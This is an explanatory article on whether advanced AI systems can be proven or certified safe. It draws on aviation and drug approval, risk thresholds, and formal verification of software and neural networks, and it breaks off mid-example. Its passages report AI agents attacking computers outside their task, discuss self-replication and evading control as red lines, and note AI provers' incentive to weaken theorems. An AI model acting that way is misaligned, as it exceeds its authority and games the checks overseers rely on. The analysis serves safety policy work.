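# Whether AI safety can be proven, and why regulators struggle to certify advanced AI systems as safe

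## What certifying a technology as safe involves

In safety certification, an authorised body examines a product and formally states that it meets a requirement. Most countries require some form of certification before airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors can be used. In recent years, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have discussed whether the most capable AI systems should go through something similar. Regulators certify airliners even though nobody can strictly prove them safe, so the common objection that nobody can prove an AI system safe does not by itself rule out certification.

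The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on information policy. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) gives a working definition of certification as an independent body's declaration that a system has met criteria set in advance. The system must therefore be independently evaluated first. Certification can be voluntary, as a mark that helps buyers choose. When the law requires it before release, the NTIA calls it licensing. Writers on AI policy also call this approval regulation, meaning that a developer may not release a product until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety.

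A safety certificate for any product has six parts. The first is a claim about the product, and the second is a threshold, the level of risk above which the claim fails. The third is evidence, which comes from test rigs, prototypes and earlier products. The claim concerns years of future use by people who took no part in the tests, so the fourth part is an inference from the evidence to the claim. The fifth is an examiner's judgment of whether the evidence and the inference support the claim. The sixth is a period of validity, with conditions that can end it early. A weakness in any one part can undermine the whole certificate. For example, ten thousand test results establish little if nobody has defined a pass, and defining one precisely doesn't help if no obtainable evidence can show whether the product meets it.

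### The type certificate of an airliner

Regulators approve an airliner by issuing a type certificate, which covers the design and so every aircraft the manufacturer later builds to it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The applicant carries the burden of proof, so it loses if the question of safety stays open. It must show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and provide a statement that it has complied. The FAA then examines the design, completes tests and inspections, and makes its own finding on compliance. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The FAA's procedure for type certification, *Order 8110.4C* (2022), treats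 generating compliance data, substantiating the data and finding compliance as separate activities, with further tasks after certification.

The FAA approves a fixed design. This type design consists of drawings, specifications, dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes, and unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the applicant may not change the aircraft between its own checks and the FAA's tests. The standards are mostly fixed too, since the rules in force on the day of application normally apply. If those rules do not adequately cover a novel feature of the design, the FAA writes special conditions for it, aimed at a level of safety equal to the existing standard.

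The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to show that an aircraft's equipment and systems are safe. Engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working or worked incorrectly, alone or in combination with others. They list the resulting failure conditions and assign each one a severity class, which determines how often it is allowed to occur.

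| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Guideline probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
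| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. It comes from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s while working on the supersonic airliner Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100). The FAA has kept the number because decades of service have shown the resulting level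 of safety to be acceptable.

A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A condition with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour would occur 0.09 times on average over the life of that fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition ever to happen to any aircraft of the type.

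No manufacturer can observe a rate that low, but redundancy lets engineers calculate it from higher rates, which they can estimate using component tests and service records. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a backup has already failed unnoticed and the main unit then fails too. If the chance that the backup is dead at a given moment is 1 in 1,000, and the main unit fails once in a million hours, the combination has a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

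Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the faults are independent. A leak, a voltage surge or a design mistake shared by both units can disable the main and backup together. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. This rule has narrow exceptions. An applicant may argue from physics or experience, but not from probabilities, that a failure would not happen. The applicant also does not have to assume that a single failure coincides with extremely remote operating or environmental conditions, and the FAA may accept other properly justified combinations of a failure with such conditions case by case.

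Design mistakes need separate treatment from wear. A pump wears out at a measurable rate, whereas a wrong line of code is there from the first flight and causes a failure only when certain conditions trigger it. In simple systems, engineers used to find such mistakes by testing exhaustively. In complex ones, the FAA accepts that this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system could be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It then relies on development assurance, a planned and systematic effort to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the possible effects are worse. Confidence in the product therefore depends partly on confidence in how it was developed. The main standard for software is DO-178C. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that it requires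 documentation and traceability throughout the program's life.

Aviation certification does not always rely on probabilities. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, so specialists judge whether the warnings are clear and the workload is manageable, using simulator or flight tests in complex cases. Some evacuation equipment is exempt from the probability rule because evacuations vary too much to define the scenarios. For this equipment, the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

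The rules in the eCFR then require at least 150 hours of flying to establish "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable, or 300 hours if it has turbine engines of a type new to certified aircraft. The British rule, in the UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests*, has the same minimums. Three hundred hours are far too few to reveal an event expected once in a billion hours. In the safety assessment, ground, simulator and flight tests instead check that a given failure has the effect the engineers predicted.

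The legal requirement is "extremely improbable", with no figure given, and a calculated probability below one in a billion will not satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Once issued, a type certificate normally lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. The holder must report listed faults, such as engine failures and fires caused by a defective system, within 24 hours of confirming them. A sufficiently extensive change to the design requires a new certificate.

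Certification can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from one sensor. The FAA had certified the design, and Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within seconds. Congress changed the law in 2020, instructing that applicants document failure modes, and pilots' response times to them, more clearly. The FAA issued guidance to carry out that instruction in 2024.

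### Drug approval

Medicines are approved differently, because nobody can calculate what a molecule will do in a human body from a list of the body's parts. Laboratory and animal studies come first, then small trials in people, then larger ones. The central evidence is the randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns patients to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. Because random assignment makes the groups alike, the drug probably caused any large enough difference in their health afterwards. The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration, then weighs benefits against harms. It approves a fixed product at stated doses for a stated use and kind of patient. Monitoring continues after approval because side effects too rare to appear among a few thousand trial patients may emerge only then.

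Drug approval is relevant to AI because it shows that regulators can certify something without fully understanding how it works. To do this, they rely more heavily on the trial being similar to actual use. The pills sold must match the pills tested, and the patients in the trial must resemble the people who will take the drug.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Current frontier models are neural networks, mathematical functions that use billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The parameters start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, and measures the error. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced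 the error, adjusts them all slightly to match, and repeats the process across trillions of fragments. Later stages of training adjust the parameters in the same way to favour answers that people or other programs rate highly, and solutions that pass automatic checks.

Engineers choose a network's structure, its training data and the measure of error, but they do not choose the parameters individually, and most could not say what a given parameter is for. An aircraft's type design records what each part does. A model's list of parameters is just as exact but does not include this information, and researchers who study the insides of these networks have so far recovered only some of it.

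A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. A surrounding program treats certain outputs as commands (to run code, open a page or send a message, for example), carries them out and returns the results to the model as new input. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. Mistakes can then cause direct damage, such as deleting a database, even when the model's parameters are the same as before.

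Lawmakers have found such models hard to classify. The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk mainly by its intended use, such as assessing job applicants. Kierans and colleagues note that for general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm, the Act instead uses capability, and presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model and does not depend on how the model will be used.

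### Proof, test, assurance and certification

People who ask whether AI can be "proven safe" may be asking about proof, testing, assurance or certification. Proof, which engineers call formal verification, is a mathematical demonstration that a model of a system meets its specification for every input covered. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Testing means running the system on selected inputs under known conditions and recording what it does. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in use. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets a stated requirement.

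Proof, certification and well-founded confidence can each exist without the others. A proof may concern a description of the system that leaves out the part that fails. Regulators certified the 737 MAX, but the confidence behind the certificate was misplaced. Engineers can also have good grounds for trusting a machine that no authority has examined.

### What aircraft and drugs have that frontier models lack

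Licensing AI the way regulators license aircraft or drugs is difficult because a frontier model has no stated use. An airliner's flight manual sets out the conditions in which it may fly, and a drug's label names the illness it treats. The same frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and run a company's purchasing. Its developer can forbid certain uses, but a list of prohibitions doesn't give an examiner a defined set of conditions to test against. A product built on the model for a single job does have a stated use, so it is easier to certify than the model itself.

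Advanced AI systems also lack a known set of ways to fail. Even complex software can have one, as an FAA example shows. The software that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind near the ground, may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. An engineer can assess each of these without following every line of code. A model that can produce free text, or take any action a computer permits, has no comparable short list, and without one, no one can set a permitted probability for each failure condition.

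It is less clear whether an AI product is stable enough to certify. A developer can freeze a model's parameters and copy them exactly, whereas an aircraft factory cannot make perfect copies of a wing. But the product people use also includes instructions, filters and tools. The developer or a customer can change any of these in an afternoon, or train the model further. An AI company may also replace its leading model several times in five years, which is how long an application to certify an airliner stays open.

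## Deciding what counts as safe enough

Whoever designs a safety certificate must first define "safe" with a specification and a risk threshold. Otherwise there is no exact statement to prove and no rule for deciding whether a system passes a test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that defining safety is fairly simple for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. He said it is harder for general AI systems because their possible harms vary as widely as their uses.

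### Red lines

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, given to the US Senate in December 2023, Russell (2023) wanted developers to show that their systems are safe before release, but admitted that "safe" was "too general and ill-defined" to serve as the requirement. As a minimum, he proposed that developers prove their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information or defaming real people. A system that crossed one of these red lines would come off the market at once. Russell called the red lines necessary but not sufficient for safety, and expected them to lead developers to research how to predict and control their systems.

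Russell and eight co-authors developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They distinguish unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must avoid even when a user asks for them. Ideally, a red line is well defined and measurable, forbids something society plainly regards as severely harmful, and applies everywhere. Two of their examples, self-replication and breaking into computers, are hard to define exactly, even though they seem to meet all these conditions.

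Under one proposed rule, AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a large job overnight, and the agent starts twenty more sessions of the same model to share the work. The model's parameters never leave the developer's servers, so in one sense the agent has copied nothing, yet twenty-one agents are now running. Banning this would forbid a useful way of working, but a rule that covered only the copying of parameters would miss an agent that opened new accounts and kept itself running through them. In the version Russell gave to Handelsblatt, a system may not replicate without human permission, which leaves open whether the instruction to finish overnight counts as permission. An engineer could settle the matter by capping the number of running sessions and listing the machines that may hold the parameters. Both limits are easy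 to check, but neither is quite what people have in mind when they agree that AI should not replicate.

Some break-ins are easy to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Any sensible rule against break-ins would forbid that. But companies also hire specialists to break into their own networks, so whether the same commands are a crime can depend on a contract the AI system may never see. Suppose testers tell a model that a network is simulated, but a set-up mistake has connected it to the internet and the model breaks into real computers. The model has broken the rule if the rule depends on what the computers' owners allowed, but perhaps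 not if it depends on what the testers said. A list of permitted network addresses would remove the ambiguity, but it would not stop an agent from misusing a stolen password on a listed machine.

Other red lines are even harder to define. The World Economic Forum paper acknowledges that what counts as effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the user's intent and background knowledge, and that defamation law differs between countries.

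### Whether safety belongs to the model or to its use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think safety usually depends on the user in this way. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying who is using it and where. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. Because the model isn't shown the page, it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They make a similar argument about biological weapons, because most of the questions a would-be terrorist would ask are about biology in general.

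An examiner may also be unable to tell whether a single answer about computer security is safe just by reading it. Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a web server and asks for every flaw that would let a stranger in. The model correctly lists three flaws and explains how to trigger each. The server's maintainer needs this answer to repair the flaws, but an intruder could use it to break in. Whether it does harm depends on who has it, how fast the maintainer issues a repair and how many operators install that repair.

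Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also want regulators to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other technology. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it could mislead a regulator who judges many. Each model could pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk keeps rising.

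Their argument is mostly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense for the model itself and others for the system or its deployment, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

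Some capabilities would also be dangerous in almost any setting. If a model could find an unknown flaw, write a program to exploit it, break in, spread to other machines and erase the traces, one hostile or careless user among millions would be enough to cause harm. The phishing argument is also weaker for agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context needed to recognise the fraud, while a model that only writes the email lacks that context. When agents choose their own targets, as in the incident Amodei describes, the user's intentions are no longer enough to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable.

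Certifiers would need to examine both the model and the products built on it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls work on frontier models "upstream" because it typically looks at properties that matter beyond any one application, such as the ability to evade human control. An upstream certificate could cover a few red lines and dangerous capabilities, but it would not show that a hospital can rely on the model to sort patients by urgency.

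### The risks regulators already tolerate

Even a perfectly clear specification needs a threshold for acceptable risk, unless the developer can prove that the system will never violate it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets thresholds for the risk of death. It treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them for the wider good, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below about 1 in a million a year, the regulator considers a risk broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable if it brings benefits and whoever creates it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

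HSE describes these figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for instance, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit for workers.

HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency of accidents killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

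Limits on individual risk give strange results when an accident could kill everyone, because each person's risk then equals the probability of the accident. An AI system with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of ending humanity would be right at the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets for the public. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 800,000 deaths a year. HSE does recognise that society may regard some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely.

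### Russell's ceiling

In January 2026, Russell told Handelsblatt that the acceptable risk of human extinction would presumably be zero. No test can establish a risk of zero, but he has since given a figure that a developer could aim for. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Guardian article, says he wants the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems to be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. He contrasted this with the estimates of 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 that he attributes to some heads of AI companies. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports that Russell likens the acceptable level to the risk from an asteroid strike and says we are off by a factor of ten million.

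That factor probably overstates the gap, because the ceiling is a yearly rate, whereas people who put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 usually mean the total risk from developing it. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, makes the general point that some risks make sense per year and others only per one-time event. A 1 in 10 risk spread evenly over 50 years would be about 1 in 475 a year, which is still around 210,000 times Russell's ceiling.

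Regulators also have to specify whether a ceiling applies to each system or to all of them together, because small risks add up. If each system has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, it has a probability 1 − *p* of not causing one. If the risks are independent, the probability that *n* systems cause no catastrophe in *T* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ, or roughly *n* × *T* × *p* when that product is small.

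| Risk per system per year | One system for 50 years | 100 systems for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 | About 39% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 2 million | About 1 in 20,000 |

If Russell's ceiling covers the whole world and 100 systems share it equally, each may contribute a risk of only 1 in 10 billion a year. British regulators split the risk for Concorde in the same way. The table assumes that systems fail independently, which is doubtful for AI because copies of one model share its flaws. Shared flaws make the chance of at least one catastrophe lower than in the table, but make it more likely that many copies fail together.

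### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that regulators list categories of large-scale risk and set a threshold for each. Developers would then have to show that their activities keep every risk below its threshold. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the company's security, safety culture and emergency planning. Developers would have to make a positive case that the risk is low, so finding no sign of danger would not be enough.

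The paper gives illustrative thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power. It doesn't give a period for any of these. If the figures are yearly, the one for loss of control allows a thousand times as much risk as Russell's ceiling. If they cover the whole life of a model, the difference depends on how long the model stays in use.

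The categories are also loosely defined. One is that AI leads to "an unprecedented concentration of power without adequate societal precautions". Before anyone could calculate a probability for that, the regulator would have to say how much power is unprecedented and which precautions are adequate. Without those definitions, nobody could check the number. The table is meant as a starting point, and regulators would still have a lot of work to do.

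### Who may set the threshold

Engineers can estimate a risk, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much of it other people should bear. British nuclear regulators acknowledge this. The Health and Safety Executive published its first account of tolerable nuclear risk in 1988, on Sir Frank Layfield's recommendation, because it believed the public should have accurate information about industrial risks. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates the industry, uses numerical targets that are not legal limits. It explains in its guidance that they derive from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy statements.

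The public sometimes wants more protection than the measured risk would suggest. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people, even though the historical risk of death was low. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a public consultation had confirmed the demand for licensing.

NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports Russell's appeal to governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence from AI. Some bills now specify sizes of harm, but a UK committee has found that acceptable harm remains undefined. Until it is defined, developers in effect choose the level of risk each time they release a model. According to Fortune (2026), Russell worries that governments are struggling to keep pace with AI while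 companies are locked in a race. National limits would also leave some of the people at risk without a say. People living near the Canvey Island plants could vote for the Parliament that discussed the risk, but a loss of control over AI could kill people in countries that had no part in setting the threshold.

### Whether a number means anything for an event that has never happened

There are no past cases of humanity losing control of AI, so any estimate of its probability rests on judgment, and judgments vary widely. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who in 2011 put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers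 in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey shows that concern is widespread among experts, but it doesn't measure the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a good reason not to treat a 10% risk as a fact about AI. Regulators could still set a ceiling on risk, since a developer can make safer choices until it meets the ceiling.

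A developer also doesn't need to know the true risk to meet a ceiling, but it does need evidence that the risk cannot plausibly be higher than the limit. Open University course material similarly explains that a one-in-a-million risk estimate is an upper bound, and that the real risk is probably lower and could be zero. Aircraft engineers can rely on measured failure rates for parts, but nobody has such data for loss of control, so there would currently be little evidence for a claim of 1 in 100 million. The ceiling can still show that a developer has failed. If a developer believes its own technology carries a 10% risk, it is so far above the limit that the exact figure hardly matters.

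Regulators can also learn from smaller failures. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after earlier flights had returned with unexpected erosion in their booster seals. He argued that equipment behaving in ways its designers did not expect is a warning, and that surviving it before does not guarantee surviving it again. By this reasoning, when AI agents attack computers nobody asked them to attack, the attacks are evidence about loss of control, even if the damage is minor.

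When no credible number is available, a regulator may fall back on established good practice. HSE says good practice controls most hazards effectively but may not exist for new ones. A regulator can also prohibit an activity. In 1967, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, because no one was confident that any control measure would work.

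## What can be proved about software and neural networks

Engineers can prove that an ordinary program will never violate its specification, and in 2026 AI systems made such proofs far cheaper to produce. They can prove much less about trained neural networks, where proofs require either a small network or a narrow property.

### The parts of a formal proof

A short program can compute the absolute value of a whole number x by returning −x if x is negative and x otherwise. To prove that the result is never negative, an engineer first needs a system model, a mathematical description of how the program runs. In this example, the model treats x as a whole number of any size. The specification is that the result is at least 0 for every x, and the proof has two cases. If x is negative, the program returns −x, which is positive. Otherwise, it returns x, which is at least 0. The engineer writes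 the model, specification and proof in a formal language, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones.

The proof is correct, but the real program can return a negative number. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold −2,147,483,648 but nothing above 2,147,483,647. Negating the lowest number gives a result that doesn't fit, and on most machines it wraps round to the same negative number. The system model left out this limit. A tester who picked inputs at random would hit this input about once in 4.3 billion tries. With a model of 32-bit arithmetic, the first case of the proof would fail.

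The specification is also incomplete. A program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy it, since 0 isn't negative, so the engineer needs to add that the result equals x or −x. The checker can't catch either mistake, because it only tests whether the conclusion follows from the definitions.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a proof checker, because the checker is a small program that has itself been verified. If an AI system writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the system has to try again. Examiners therefore don't need to trust the author of a proof, as they would with most other evidence a developer can submit.

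### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years.

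According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the seL4 kernel's binary code, the form a processor runs, implements the behaviour in its abstract specification "and nothing more". This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The developers also proved security properties, including integrity, which means that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change. But they warn that not every property is available on every type of processor, and that users may expect things of the kernel that the proofs do not cover.

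seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. They assume that the hardware works as described and that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct. The proof starts only once the kernel has loaded, so it leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof assumes that they are absent or behave properly. The proof that secrets do not leak also excludes timing, so one program might still learn something about another from how long an operation takes.

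The developers consider this list of assumptions a strength, since someone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines. They advise anyone worried about the proof to question the assumptions first. An examiner certifying a product built on seL4 would spend most of the effort checking that its hardware and devices match the ones in the proof.

### Proofs written by AI

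Formal verification took 20 person-years for one small kernel, which made it too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

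The project started from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz tests open-source code by fuzzing, which means running a small test program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of these tests into theorems: for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

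Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs, and Rocq, an established proof checker, accepted them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report. The report also says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files.

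These theorems are much weaker than the one for seL4. They cover only the path that each test takes through a library, and other paths may contain bugs. They also concern crashes and failed checks, not whether results are correct, so a compression library could lose half of every file and still satisfy its theorem unless the original test checked for that. The system model is a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor, a type less common than those in most laptops and phones. OpenNET notes that multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs and faulty hardware could still cause problems.

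In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind verified security guarantees of the code behind the Signal messaging app, which are closer to what users want from a program. One guarantee is that someone who steals a current key cannot read earlier messages. The team's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, whose correctness Lean's checker cannot verify. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind as saying that human experts reviewed every specification. As a further check, the team put two old bugs back into the code and proved that each one violated a theorem.

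The Signal proof also has limits. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers a small command-line program for one-to-one messages, excludes key generation, and assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats and the phone apps among the parts the team did not verify. The proof doesn't protect messages from someone who can read the screen of an unlocked phone.

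Both projects verified compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for x86, the processor family in most servers, and the proof covers the whole run of a program under Linux. The assumption about unusual processors will therefore probably matter less over time.

### When the theorem is the wrong one

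As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the main source of error. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes what happens when an AI system writes the system model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two. One team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database program that uses a published method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude essentially returned the model from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

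Another example from Tolmach and Klaus shows how a false statement can get a valid proof. Researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 3² × 5 = 45. The tool's formal version required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, an impossible assumption implies anything, so the formal version could be proved even though the original claim was false. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

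Testing can help to check a specification. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python programming language and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. According to OpenNET, the team then ran over 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. The tests gave evidence that the formal description matched Python as people use it, which the proof could not show.

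The same methods would work on much of the software around a frontier model, such as the program that carries out its commands and the filter that checks its permissions. A developer could prove, for example, that an agent's software never contacts a network address outside an approved list. To rule out misuse of the approved addresses, the developer would have to prove something about the trained neural network itself or, as some researchers propose, check the agent's actions against a verified model of the world.

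### Exact checks of a neural network

A trained network is easy to describe exactly. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The developer knows every parameter, so there is little doubt about the system model. The specification and the proof are the difficult parts.

Researchers mostly use specifications written only in terms of numbers. A common one for image classifiers is local robustness, which requires the label to stay the same as long as no pixel of a given picture changes by more than a small amount. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used specifications from aviation to study 45 networks for an experimental system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. One specification required the network to give the option "clear of conflict" a suitable score whenever the other aircraft was far away and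 much slower than the drone.

The networks in *Reluplex* use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Fixing which units are on makes the network a linear function, and standard methods can then check the specification quickly. But a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Each drone network had 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

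Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is easy to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. One of these problems is finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each of the form "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. One network can compute this for every condition and add up the results, while further units force the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast exact checker for ReLU networks would therefore solve the logic problem too.

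This result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to check. *Reluplex* proved several properties of the drone networks. It also found inputs that violated other properties, which a developer can use to repair the network.

### Bound propagation

Most current tools calculate ranges instead of trying every pattern. They start with the range of each input, work out the range of each unit in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. If the whole output range satisfies the specification, this proves that the network does too. If it doesn't, the network may violate the specification, or the calculated ranges may just be too wide.

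A tiny network shows how ranges become too wide. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*).

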